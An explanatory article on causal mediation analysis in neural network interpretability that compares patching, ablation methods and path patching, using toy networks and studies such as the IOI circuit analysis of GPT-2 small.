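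In an appendix, Vig and colleagues ran a more demanding check. For every head and every Winobias example, they measured the change from patching the head while the rest of the network ran on one pronoun, and again while it ran on the other. They plotted one change, the total indirect effect, against the other, the pure indirect effect. Without interaction, every point would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78.

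The slope shows that the two effects agree on average. The R² shows that about a fifth of the variation in the total indirect effect is unexplained by the pure one, so interaction may still matter in individual cases. One outlier, omitted from the plot for legibility, has a pure indirect effect of 0.60 and a total indirect effect of 1.07, so the interaction for that head and prompt is 0.47, more than three quarters of the pure effect. The results also cover only selected prompts, since the main Winobias analyses leave out examples with negative or small total effects.

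The main patterns for attention also appeared in two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Evidence from models that fill in missing words, such as BERT, was mixed. In one version of BERT, the indirect effects were concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another.

### Other questions under the same name

The next studies kept the vocabulary of mediation but did not all measure the same thing.

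*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) stayed closest to the original design. It measured the indirect effects of neurons on subject–verb agreement and compared them across kinds of sentence. It found that the models relied on similar neurons for sentences with similar structures, but had two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the syntax. A neuron may therefore contribute to agreement in only some sentences. Unlike gender bias on Winobias, the preference for the correct verb did not necessarily grow with model size.

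Ban and colleagues replaced the pure indirect effect with the total one in their study of whether two people did something separately or together. Their data set has 164 pairs of sentences with predicates such as "laughed" and 164 with ambiguous predicates such as "pushed a rock". Judged by accuracy, the six models seemed not to make the distinction at all, because they accepted the inference from the pair to one person almost every time. That inference is right for "laughed" but counts as wrong for "pushed a rock".

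In five of the six models, however, the total effect of an ambiguous predicate was to significantly raise the odds of rejecting the inference, even though the final answer hardly ever changed. In one version of DeBERTa, the log odds rose by 0.856 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. A single neuron in that model had an indirect effect of 0.67, nearly four fifths of the total.

This means that most of the increase would have disappeared if that neuron had kept its earlier value while everything else changed. It doesn't follow that the neuron could produce the increase alone, which a pure indirect effect would measure, or that the other neurons account for only the remaining fifth. Total indirect effects can overlap, just as the two total effects in the toy network add up to 13 although the whole effect is 9.

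Ban and colleagues also used a less precise contrast than "key" and "keys". They replaced the predicate with a randomly chosen one of the other type, so the words changed along with the property of interest. Averaging over many replacements helps, but for any one pair, such as "laughed" and "pushed a rock", a neuron's share of the effect reflects all the differences between the two predicates.

### Noise instead of a second prompt

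Meng and colleagues used noise instead of a second sentence in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They called their method causal tracing and used it to look for where a model stores facts. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model first runs normally and predicts "Paris". In a second run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", with a standard deviation three times that of the vectors, and the model no longer predicts "Paris". In a third run, the experimenter keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its value from the normal run. The increase in the probability of "Paris" from the second run to the third is the indirect effect of that state.

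Here x1 is the intact prompt, x0 is the noisy one, and the experiment is denoising, so it measures a pure indirect effect. Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over many factual prompts for each layer and position, and could compare the results with the average total effect of removing the noise. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts at the last token of the subject.

The baseline affects which components the comparison identifies. Comparing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum would identify components that distinguish one landmark from another, while comparing it with noise identifies components that carry any useful information about the subject, including that it is a landmark. Mueller and colleagues consider the comparison with noise closer to ablation than to a contrast between two prompts, and they warn that the randomness makes the results more variable and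 harder to interpret. The restored state still has a value that the network produced on a real sentence, but the rest of the network is processing something that isn't text.

Meng and colleagues supported their conclusion by editing the weights at different places to change a fact. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, in line with the tracing results. This seems to be strong evidence because an edit's success doesn't depend on how an effect is defined. But Mueller and colleagues cite later work by Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that the places with the largest causal effects are not always the best places to edit. An indirect effect means that information passes through a state on its way to the output, but the model may store that information somewhere else.

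### The usual score in current work

The measure used in these studies has become routine. In their 2026 survey, Mueller and colleagues describe the indirect effect as the typical score for deciding which components matter for a task, and the direct effect as more rarely used. Researchers also apply the indirect effect to objects that nobody patched in 2020, such as directions in activation space that combine many neurons. They can measure a component's effect on other components as well as on the model's final answer. Some methods find the components with the largest effects on the answer, then the components with the largest effects on those, and continue backwards through the network.

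The term "indirect effect" is now used more loosely. The survey defines it as the change in output when the model runs on an input x with the mediator's value replaced. The new value may be taken from another prompt, or it may be an average or a constant such as zero, so not every indirect effect in this sense is a natural one. The definition also doesn't specify which prompt is x, so it covers both the pure and the total indirect effect.

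Large models have too many neurons for one patched run each, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron at once. Multiplying it by the difference between the two activations gives

estimated effect = (rate of change of Y with m) × (M(x1) − M(x0)).

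In the toy network, where Y = 2d + 3m + 4dm, the gradient of Y with respect to m is 3 + 4d. The input on which we take the gradient determines which effect we estimate. The baseline input gives 3, the pure indirect effect, and the changed input gives 7, the total indirect effect. Both estimates are exact because Y is linear in m. In a real network the output usually isn't linear, and Mueller and colleagues describe the method as a fast approximation that can be inaccurate.

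### When a component carries everything

There is one case in which an indirect effect translates directly into a description of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, study when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated one. For mediation, the simple model has three variables: the input X, the mediator Z and the output Y. They show that Z mediates the effect completely, meaning that its indirect effect equals the total effect, exactly when the simple model is a chain,

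X → Z → Y,

with no direct arrow from X to Y.

Their indirect effect is the pure one, which equals the total effect when Y(x0, M(x1)) = Y(x1, M(x1)). In that case, once the mediator has its x1 value, the output is the same whether the rest of the network receives x0 or x1. If this is true for every pair of inputs, the direct arrow from input to output is unnecessary, because the output depends on the input only through the mediator, at least for mediator values that some input produces.

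The condition has to hold for every pair and in both directions. In the earlier case where either route is enough, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Going from x0 to x1, the pure indirect effect and the total effect are both 1, which looks like complete mediation. But going from x1 to x0, the total effect is −1 and the indirect effect is 0, because the bypass can produce the outcome without the mediator. An experimenter who tested only the first direction would wrongly conclude that the only route runs through the mediator.

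A full layer, taken across all positions, always passes this test because nothing bypasses it. A single head can pass only if the paths around it make no difference to the output on any pair of inputs under study. Most heads carry only part of an effect, so their diagrams keep the direct arrow from input to output. Their indirect effect still correctly measures the result of one patch, but it doesn't determine how the direct and indirect routes combine.

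## The view that a component's role is what its removal costs

Another way to measure what a component does is to disable it and see how much the output changes. Interpretability researchers call this ablation. On this view, an attention head matters for the IOI task if GPT-2 small does worse at the task without it. The later layers still need some value where the head's output would have been, so "without it" always means "with something else in its place". If m* is the replacement, then on an input x

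ablation cost = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, m*).

The kinds of ablation differ only in how they choose m*, but that choice determines which causal effect the experiment measures.

### The case for removal

Ablation works on one prompt at a time, whereas patching between prompts requires someone to design a partner for every prompt. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the two prompts usually share all but a few tokens, and that each task needs its own recipe for making pairs. In one task, the model should complete sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Researchers made the partner by changing the first year to end in 01, so that any ending would be valid. More general behaviours may have no suitable partner.

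Ablation can also find components that patching misses because they have the same activation on both prompts. Setting such a component to another value may damage the output on both prompts.

Epidemiologists also argue for fixing a mediator at a chosen level on the grounds that it can be done in practice. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, review a long debate in which Robins and others objected that no randomised trial could estimate a natural effect. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so part of their higher rate of breast cancer comes from better detection. A health service could give every woman a mammogram, but it cannot give each untreated woman the mammograms she would have had under treatment. Naimi and colleagues therefore recommend controlled direct effects.

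They add that attempts to make natural effects practical tend to turn them into controlled ones. Pearl describes a natural effect as the result of disabling a link. But explaining how to disable the link means naming an extra variable on it and setting that variable to some level, which gives a controlled effect of the extra variable.

A natural effect can also mislead about what an intervention would achieve. According to *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, a pure indirect effect of 50% of the total doesn't imply that blocking the mediator would prevent half of the outcomes due to the exposure. In the toy network, the pure indirect effect is 3 out of 9, or a third of the total, but holding the mediator at 0 reduces the effect of the input from 9 to 2, a drop of more than three quarters.

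Controlled effects require setting the mediator to the same value for everyone, which the Australian biostatistics group ViCBiostat (2020) describes in its slides as an unrealistic intervention too.

The argument from practicality is weaker for networks, because patching in an activation from another prompt is as easy as setting it to zero. It still applies when someone wants to change a model permanently. An engineer who deletes a head to make a model smaller needs a replacement for its output that works on every prompt, because users don't supply a second prompt to patch from. The drop in performance after ablation measures what the engineer would lose, although it may be smaller than the head's usual contribution if other components compensate.

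### From costs to controlled effects

An ablation cost is not itself a controlled direct effect. The cost compares two values of the mediator on the same input, whereas the controlled direct effect compares two inputs with the mediator held at m*. Subtracting the cost on x0 from the cost on x1 connects them:

cost on x1 − cost on x0

= [Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x1, m*)] − [Y(x0, M(x0)) − Y(x0, m*)]

= [Y(x1, M(x1)) − Y(x0, M(x0))] − [Y(x1, m*) − Y(x0, m*)]

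= total effect − controlled direct effect at m*.

In the toy network with m* = 0.5, ablation lowers the output on x1 from 9 to 5.5 and raises the output on x0 from 0 to 1.5. The reduction is therefore 3.5 on x1 and −1.5 on x0. The difference between these is 5, which equals the total effect of 9 minus the controlled direct effect of 4.

VanderWeele calls this difference the portion eliminated, because it is the part of the input's effect that would disappear if the mediator were held at m*. It is the same remainder that turned out earlier to be an unreliable measure of the indirect effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* goes further and denies that it has any meaningful causal interpretation when exposure and mediator interact. That seems too strict. The remainder isn't an indirect effect, but it answers a clear question, and VanderWeele's four-way decomposition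 shows what it contains:

portion eliminated = reference interaction + mediated interaction + pure indirect effect = −2 + 4 + 3 = 5.

Eliminating an effect differs from mediating it because of the reference interaction. Suppose a gene makes smoking more dangerous but has no influence on how much people smoke. Smoking mediates none of the gene's effect on health, yet much of that effect would disappear if nobody smoked.

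Fixing the mediator's activation at 1 on both inputs makes the toy network match this case. The outputs are then 3 and 9, so the total effect is 6. The pure and total indirect effects are both zero, because patching replaces 1 with 1. Setting the mediator to 0 changes the outputs to 0 and 2, so ablation reduces the total effect from 6 to 2. The mediator carries no information about the change of input, but most of the bypass's effect depends on it.

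Ablating the component on x1 alone would be less informative here. The difference is 9 − 2 = 7, but the component contributes 3 of that on x0 as well. To measure how much of the response to a change depends on a component, the experimenter has to ablate it on both inputs.

### Why zero is arbitrary

Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. In a transformer, each head adds its output to the residual stream, so a zeroed head adds nothing, as if it had been removed. But the later layers have adapted during training to the head's usual output, and if part of that output is constant, they may rely on it.

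To see the consequence, let the component in the toy network write m = x + 1 instead of m = x, and let the output subtract the extra 1 again:

Y = 2d + 3(m − 1) + 4d(m − 1).

The mediator's activation is now 1 on x0 and 2 on x1. All four runs give the same outputs as before, so every natural effect is the same, but the results of zeroing change.

| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
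| Activation on x0 and x1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Outputs of the four runs | 0, 2, 3, 9 | 0, 2, 3, 9 |
| Cost of zeroing on x1 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − (−5) = 14 |
| Cost of zeroing on x0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − (−3) = 3 |
| Controlled direct effect at zero | 2 | −2 |
| Portion eliminated | 7 | 11 |

In the shifted network, removing the component has twice the effect on the output for x1, and the controlled direct effect has the opposite sign, even though both networks compute the same function of the input by the same two routes. Setting the component to zero in the shifted network is equivalent to setting it to −1 in the original, a value it never takes on either input.

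A network can be built so that zero means something is absent, though the heads of GPT-2 small were not trained this way. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to represent each human-labelled concept, such as "climb" for an aircraft or "has yellow belly" for a bird, as a separate vector. Training pushes the vector's length towards zero when the concept is absent and towards one when it is present. The stage that reads these vectors has no constant terms, so a zero vector contributes nothing to the output.

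### Averages that no prompt produces

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a data set. If x0 and x1 are equally common, the average is 0.5 in the original toy network and 1.5 in the shifted one. The average shifts by the same amount as the activations, so the costs are 3.5 and −1.5 in both networks. The earlier calculation with m* = 0.5 therefore used mean ablation.

Mean ablation fixes a component at its average activation, so the identity for the portion eliminated applies, but the component may not have that activation on any prompt. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation when they removed heads to test their IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that these experiments don't define a pure indirect effect or an interaction term, because both require an activation that some input produces.

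An unused level also makes the result depend on how later layers respond to a value that they don't normally receive. Suppose the output in the original toy network reads m² instead of m:

Y = 2d + 3m² + 4dm².

The squares of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1, so nothing changes in any of the four runs. But with m = 0.5, the output on x1 is 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 3.75. Mean ablation now changes the output by 5.25 instead of 3.5, even though the two versions behave identically for every activation the component actually has.

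### Borrowing an activation from another prompt

Resample ablation avoids this problem by using an activation recorded on another prompt. Li and Janson call it counterfactual ablation when that prompt is the paired one. On x1, this is the same experiment as noising, so the cost of 7 is also a natural effect, the total indirect effect. On x0, the cost is 0 − 3 = −3, the pure indirect effect with its sign changed. The two costs differ by 10, which is more than the whole effect of the input. This difference isn't a portion eliminated, because the mediator is replaced with a different activation on each input.

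If the other prompt is random, resampling is closely related to a family of effects that VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins introduced in 2014. These are called interventional effects, or randomised interventional effects. They give each unit a mediator value drawn at random from a population, instead of the value that this particular unit would have had. Let G(x0) be an activation drawn at random from the component's activations on all baseline prompts, and G(x1) one drawn from its activations on all changed prompts. Averaged over prompts and draws,

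- interventional direct effect = Y(x1, G(x0)) − Y(x0, G(x0))
- interventional indirect effect = Y(x1, G(x1)) − Y(x1, G(x0))

Epidemiologists can estimate interventional effects under weaker assumptions than natural effects. In their original form, the direct and indirect interventional effects need not add up to the total effect, because a prompt's own activation can differ from a randomly drawn one. *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) adapted the definitions to give an exact decomposition and extended them to several mediators.

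Resample ablation does not quite measure the interventional indirect effect. It usually compares an intact run, in which the component keeps the activation produced by the prompt, with a run that uses a random activation, whereas the interventional indirect effect compares two runs with random activations. Measuring the interventional effect therefore requires resampling in both runs.

In many experiments, the random prompts come from the whole data set. If x0 and x1 are equally common in the toy network's data, half of the draws are 0 and half are 1. The average output is (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5 on x1 and (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 on x0, so the costs are again 3.5 and −1.5. They would be the same if the output depended on m² instead of m, because the component actually takes every value drawn, and squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it.

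The identity also holds with random draws, provided they come from the same pool for both inputs. The controlled direct effect is 2 with the mediator at 0 and 6 with it at 1. Random draws give the average, 4, and subtracting this from the total effect leaves 5.

Using activations from other prompts can create an effect that no prompt has. For example, a data set might consist of pairs of prompts, half of them questions and half statements. For questions, a head's activation rises from 0 on the baseline prompt to 1 on the changed prompt, but this doesn't affect the later layers. For statements, the activation stays at 0, although the later layers would add three times its value to the output if it rose. The head therefore mediates no effect in any pair. But a statement given a random activation from the changed prompts has a 50% chance of getting a 1, which raises its output by 1.5 on average.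 Questions are unaffected, so the interventional indirect effect over the whole data set is 0.75.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson observe that replacing a component's activation can lower performance in two ways. It can delete information that the component carried about the prompt, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed activation may make the network treat the prompt as a different one. It may also conflict with information from other components, in a combination that never occurred during training. They argue that only deletion should count towards a component's importance.

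They therefore measure how well the model could perform if the component provided no information about the prompt. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant a* that makes the average loss as small as possible:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output).

The loss function L measures how far an output is from the model's own prediction rather than from the right answer, so a component that pushes the model towards a wrong answer can also count as important. There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson usually start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

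Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either. A random activation is a random choice among constants, so its average loss is an average of their losses and can't be below the lowest. The proof doesn't cover activations from the paired prompt, which depend on the prompt under test. Li and Janson call such methods partial ablation, because the replacement may still contain useful information about the prompt. They also classify the noise that Meng and colleagues added to word vectors as partial ablation.

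Li and Janson compare probability distributions over next tokens, but the squared change in output is an adequate loss for the toy network. The best constant minimises (7 − 7a)² + (3a)², so a* = 49/58, or about 0.845. The table compares all the methods on the original toy network, with x0 and x1 equally common.

| Ablation | Replacement for m | Cost on x1 | Cost on x0 | Average squared change | Causal quantity |
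|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 7 | 0 | 24.5 | Difference in costs is the portion eliminated at 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 7.25 | Difference in costs is the portion eliminated at the mean |
| Resample, random prompt | 0 or 1, equally often | 3.5 | −1.5 | 14.5 | Random draws, as in interventional effects |
| Resample, paired prompt | Activation on the other input | 7 | −3 | 29 | Total indirect effect on x1, minus the pure indirect effect on x0 |
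| Optimal | 0.845 | 1.09 | −2.53 | 3.8 | Difference in costs is the portion eliminated at a* |

Random resampling and mean ablation cause the same average drop in output, but the squared change is twice as large with resampling. On x1, a random draw either leaves the output unchanged or lowers it by 7, and squaring gives large changes more weight.

All independent ablation methods delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing. For the median component in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the minimum was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, so by this measure spoofing accounts for most of that loss.

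This is a principled way to choose m*, but the result still depends on the data set and the loss. In the toy network, a* is closer to the activation on x1 because a wrong value raises the loss more on x1 than on the other input. Li and Janson also concede that their method may not remove spoofing entirely, because every available value may convey some information.

Optimally ablating a component also leaves the output unchanged if the component has the same activation on every prompt in the task, since the best constant is that activation. In the version of the toy network with the mediator fixed at 1, optimal, mean and resample ablation all change nothing, while zeroing lowers the output by 7 on x1 and by 3 on x0. The component provides no information about the input, but the output depends on the constant it adds. Whether the network "needs" the component depends on whether removal means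 taking away what it conveys about the prompt or everything it contributes. Mean or resample ablation with a broader set of prompts could reveal this dependence if the component's activation varies across them.

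## The view that effects belong to paths, not to components

Patching and ablation give each head a single score, but a head can affect the output along several paths. It adds a vector to the residual stream, and the final step that computes the logits reads that vector. Heads and MLPs in later layers also read it and change their own outputs in response. Ordinary patching measures the combined effect of all these paths. Researchers who want to know how a network produces a behaviour, and not only where, often try to measure each path separately.

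Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that look the same when an experimenter patches whole components. In a chain, component A affects the output only through a later component B. In an amplifier, A affects the output directly, and B also reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Suppose patching A changes the output by 3 in both structures. In the chain, the whole change comes through B, while in the amplifier 1 comes directly from A and 2 comes through B. If the experimenter patches A but holds B at its old value, the output changes by 0 in the chain and by 1 in the amplifier.

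### Switching arrows on and off

Pearl's 2001 paper already defined effects along chosen paths. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) restated the definition in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* and illustrated it with AZT, an AIDS drug with harsh side effects.

In their example, AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches has a direct effect on survival. A researcher suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly. To test this, she could compare the total effect of AZT with its effect when patients take only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. In the second case, pneumonia can still affect survival directly, but not through antibiotics. Neither the natural direct nor the natural indirect effect answers her question, because the direct effect excludes every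 path through the side effects and the indirect effect includes them all.

The general definition works on a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable that depends on it:

1. Select the arrows along which the effect may travel.
2. For each variable, let the inputs that arrive along selected arrows take their current values. Hold the inputs that arrive along other arrows at the values they would have on x0.
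3. Change the input from x0 to x1 in this altered model and measure the change in the output.

If g is the set of selected arrows and Y_g is the output of the altered model, then

path-specific effect = Y_g(x1) − Y_g(x0).

Selecting only the arrow from input to output gives the pure direct effect. Selecting all the other arrows gives the pure indirect effect through all the mediators together. In the AZT example, the researcher selects every arrow except the one from antibiotics to survival. Experiments on patients cannot determine this effect, because pneumonia has to act on survival as it would with AZT and on antibiotics as it would without AZT. This structure is known as a recanting witness. In a network, the experimenter can compute the mediator's value under both conditions.

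### Two mediators and four paths

A small network with two mediators in sequence shows how path-specific effects behave:

M1 = x

M2 = x + M1

Y = x + M1 × M2

When the input is x0 = 0, M1, M2 and the output are all 0. When it is x1 = 1, M1 is 1, M2 is 2 and the output is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, so the total effect is 3. The input reaches the output by four paths. We can start from the run on x0 and switch on only one path, or start from the run on x1 and switch off only one.

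| Path | Rise when switched on alone from x0 | Fall when switched off alone from x1 |
|---|---|---|
| x → Y | 1 | 1 |
| x → M1 → Y | 0 | 2 |
| x → M2 → Y | 0 | 1 |
| x → M1 → M2 → Y | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 5 |

None of the three paths through the mediators has an effect when switched on alone, because the output multiplies M1 by M2. If only the path x → M1 → Y is on, the output receives 1 for M1 but still 0 for M2. On x1, switching that path off changes the product from 1 × 2 to 0 × 2, so the output falls by 2. Neither column adds up to the total effect.

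In ordinary patching, denoising M1 sets it to 1 on x0, which also raises M2 from 0 to 1, so the output becomes 1 × 1 = 1. The pure indirect effect of M1 is therefore 1, although neither of its two paths has any effect alone. Denoising M2 has no effect. Noising either mediator lowers the output by 2, and the path through both contributes to both scores.

To get a sum of 3, we can switch the paths on one at a time and credit each with the increase it produces. Four paths have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. The direct path always gets 1, but the remaining 2 is divided among the other three paths in one of four ways, depending on the order.

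| Direct | Via M1 only | Via M2 only | Via M1 then M2 | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The path through M1 alone accounts for two thirds of the total effect in some orders and for none of it in others. Averaging over all 24 orders gives the four paths effects of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, but averaging is again only a convention.

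Epidemiologists face the same problem when they try to separate the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure into parts that run through body mass index, through the liver enzyme GGT, and through neither. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues worked out the general case in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2015). Two mediators in sequence give four paths, and each path's effect has eight versions because each of the other three paths can be on or off. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, and exactly 24 of them equal the total effect whatever the model.

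Daniel and colleagues also point out an easy mistake with the versions in which only one path is on, which is to express each as a proportion of their sum, as an earlier study had done. That sum generally differs from the total effect, so the proportions don't give each path's share of it. In the example here, the sum is 1, and the direct path would get 100% of an effect to which it contributes only a third.

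If we treat M1 and M2 as one mediator, switching the direct path alone gives 1 and switching the combined mediator alone gives 1 × 2 = 2. These add up to 3 with no interaction. The difficulty arises only when we divide the 2 among the three mediated paths, because that division depends on the order.

### Patching one connection

A path can enter a transformer head through its queries, keys or values. The head's attention weights depend on how well the query at the current position matches the keys at that position and earlier ones, and the head uses these weights to average the values. An earlier head can therefore change which positions a later head attends to, through the later head's queries or keys, or what it copies from them, through the later head's values.

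Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure how one head, the sender, affects the output through chosen receivers. A receiver is a query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. In their experiments, x1 is an IOI prompt and x0 is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on x0 and on x1, and record the activations from both runs.
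2. Run the model on x1 again, with the sender's output replaced by its x0 value and every other head frozen at its x1 output. Recompute the MLPs and the rescaling steps as usual.
3. Record the value that each receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the model on x1 once more with no heads frozen. Insert the recorded values at the receivers and recompute everything that depends on them.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run on x1, and average the change over many pairs of prompts (more than 200 in this study).

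Freezing the other heads in the second step stops the sender from influencing the receiver through them. In the fourth step, the heads after the receiver respond normally, because the experimenter wants to know how much the connection matters to the final answer.

The experiment covers a bundle of paths. The sender's x0 value reflects everything that leads into the sender, and the receiver can reach the output by any route. The sender can also affect the receiver through MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not freeze. Geiger and colleagues note that simpler versions of path patching freeze nothing, so the bundle also includes routes through any heads between the sender and the receiver.

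This is a form of noising because the rest of the network runs on x1. Its results correspond to switching a path off, which is the last column in the table of four paths. Like any noising experiment, it can miss a connection whose effect other connections duplicate.

### How the IOI circuit came to light

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using the receivers they had just found to choose the next ones. Their first receiver was the final state of the residual stream at the last position, and they tried each head as the sender. Three heads directly raised the logit of the right name, and two lowered it.

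To find out what the three supporting heads do, Wang and colleagues measured their attention and found an average weight of 0.59 on the right name. They also simulated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

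The next receivers were the name movers' queries, which four earlier heads affected strongly. Patching the connections from these four heads made the name movers attend more to the first mention of the repeated name and less to the correct name. Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. They then used the values of the S-inhibition heads as receivers and found two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Using the keys of the induction heads as receivers, they found the previous token heads. They also searched through the keys of the S-inhibition heads and found three less clear-cut members of the duplicate token and induction groups.

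Wang and colleagues found the last group of heads only after they ablated all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages, and repeated the first search. The heads in this group were then performing much of the name movers' function.

For the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the 26 heads have the following functions. Layer and head numbering starts at 0, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

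| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use the previous token heads' record to attend to the word after the first "John", which gives the same signal by another route |
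| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring this signal to the last position and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the logit of "Mary" as a group when the name movers are missing |

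Two of the duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, are good evidence for the path view. Their effect through the values of the S-inhibition heads supports the right answer, but their effect through the keys of the same heads works against it. A single score for head 3.0 combines these effects and hides the fact that they oppose each other.

Path patching shows which heads influence each other, but not what information passes between them. To find out what the S-inhibition heads transmit, Wang and colleagues patched in their outputs from sentences constructed to reverse either the information about where the repeated name first occurs or the information about which name it is. Reversing the position lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name lowered it only to 1.77. The S-inhibition heads therefore seem to work mostly by transmitting the name's position.

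### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Wang and colleagues use the "direct effect" of a head in a different sense from mediation analysis, where a direct effect goes from the input to the output without passing through the mediator. In circuit studies, a direct effect usually goes from the mediator to the output without passing through the components in later layers.

The difference is easy to see in the two-mediator network if M1 plays the part of the head.

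| Usage | Paths included | Switched on from x0 | Switched off from x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis: from input to output, around M1 | x → Y and x → M2 → Y | 1 | 2 |
| Circuit studies: from M1 to output, around M2 | x → M1 → Y | 0 | 2 |

The two usages share no path, even though both give 2 in the last column. A head's direct effect in circuit studies is part of what mediation analysis calls the indirect effect through that head. The rest of that indirect effect runs through later components, and Wang and colleagues call this part indirect.

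Researchers also differ over what a direct path may pass through. Wang and colleagues exclude only other heads and let later MLPs respond to the change. A stricter test freezes the MLPs too, so that only the head's own vector changes in the final residual stream. A head that affects the output only through later MLPs has a direct effect by Wang and colleagues' definition but none under the stricter test.

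A head can have a large natural indirect effect but almost no direct effect on the logits. For example, the duplicate token heads act at the second "John", and their signal reaches the last position only through other heads. A small direct effect in the circuit sense therefore doesn't show that a head is unimportant.

### A separate copy of the input for every path

The original form of path patching tests one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths by rewriting the network as a tree. Whenever several later components use the same result, the researchers copy the whole computation that produced it for each one, until every path begins at its own copy of the input.

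Take a network with two layers, A and B, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output is

B(A(x) + x) + A(x) + x.

The input x appears four times in this formula, once for each path, and giving each occurrence its own name produces

B(A(d) + c) + A(b) + a.

If all four copies are equal, the network is the same as the original. To switch one path, the experimenter changes only one copy. The experimenter doesn't need to freeze any component, because the network computes every value from the copies. The two-mediator network becomes a + b × (c + d), and changing a, b, c and d from 0 to 1 one at a time reproduces the earlier tables.

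The tree also permits choices that arrows do not. Suppose two routes meet at one component and then separate again. This makes four paths, two of which can together use every arrow. Selecting those arrows would also select the other two paths, but the tree represents all four separately, so the two can be selected alone.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the tree to test claims of the form "only these paths matter". They give the paths in the claim the original input and all other paths an alternative input, and measure how much the output changes. They report

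proportion explained = 1 − (average change when the other paths switch) / (average change when all paths switch).

The paths have to switch together for this test to work. In the two-mediator network, switching on all three indirect paths together from x0 raises the output from 0 to 2, but switching them on one at a time never changes it. Testing them one at a time would therefore seem to confirm the false claim that only the direct path matters.

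Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the method on a standard explanation of induction heads. The name "Nathan" is split into two tokens, "N" and "athan". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a language model gives "athan" a high probability because "athan" followed "N" earlier. According to the explanation, a previous token head records at "athan" that "N" came before it, and an induction head uses this record to find "athan" when "N" recurs. In terms of paths, this means the induction head's keys depend on the previous token head, while its query and values depend directly on the tokens at their own positions.

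The test model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Two of its second-layer heads behaved like induction heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues switched the paths into those two heads that the explanation leaves out. On their scale, an explanation scores 0% if it is as inaccurate as claiming that the induction heads do not matter. The table gives the results as they added paths to the explanation.

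| Paths that the claim includes | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Also routes that process the same tokens through first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also routes from a few preceding tokens, to match longer patterns | 55.2% |
| Also routes that let one head repeat earlier tokens without a matching pattern | 73.5% |

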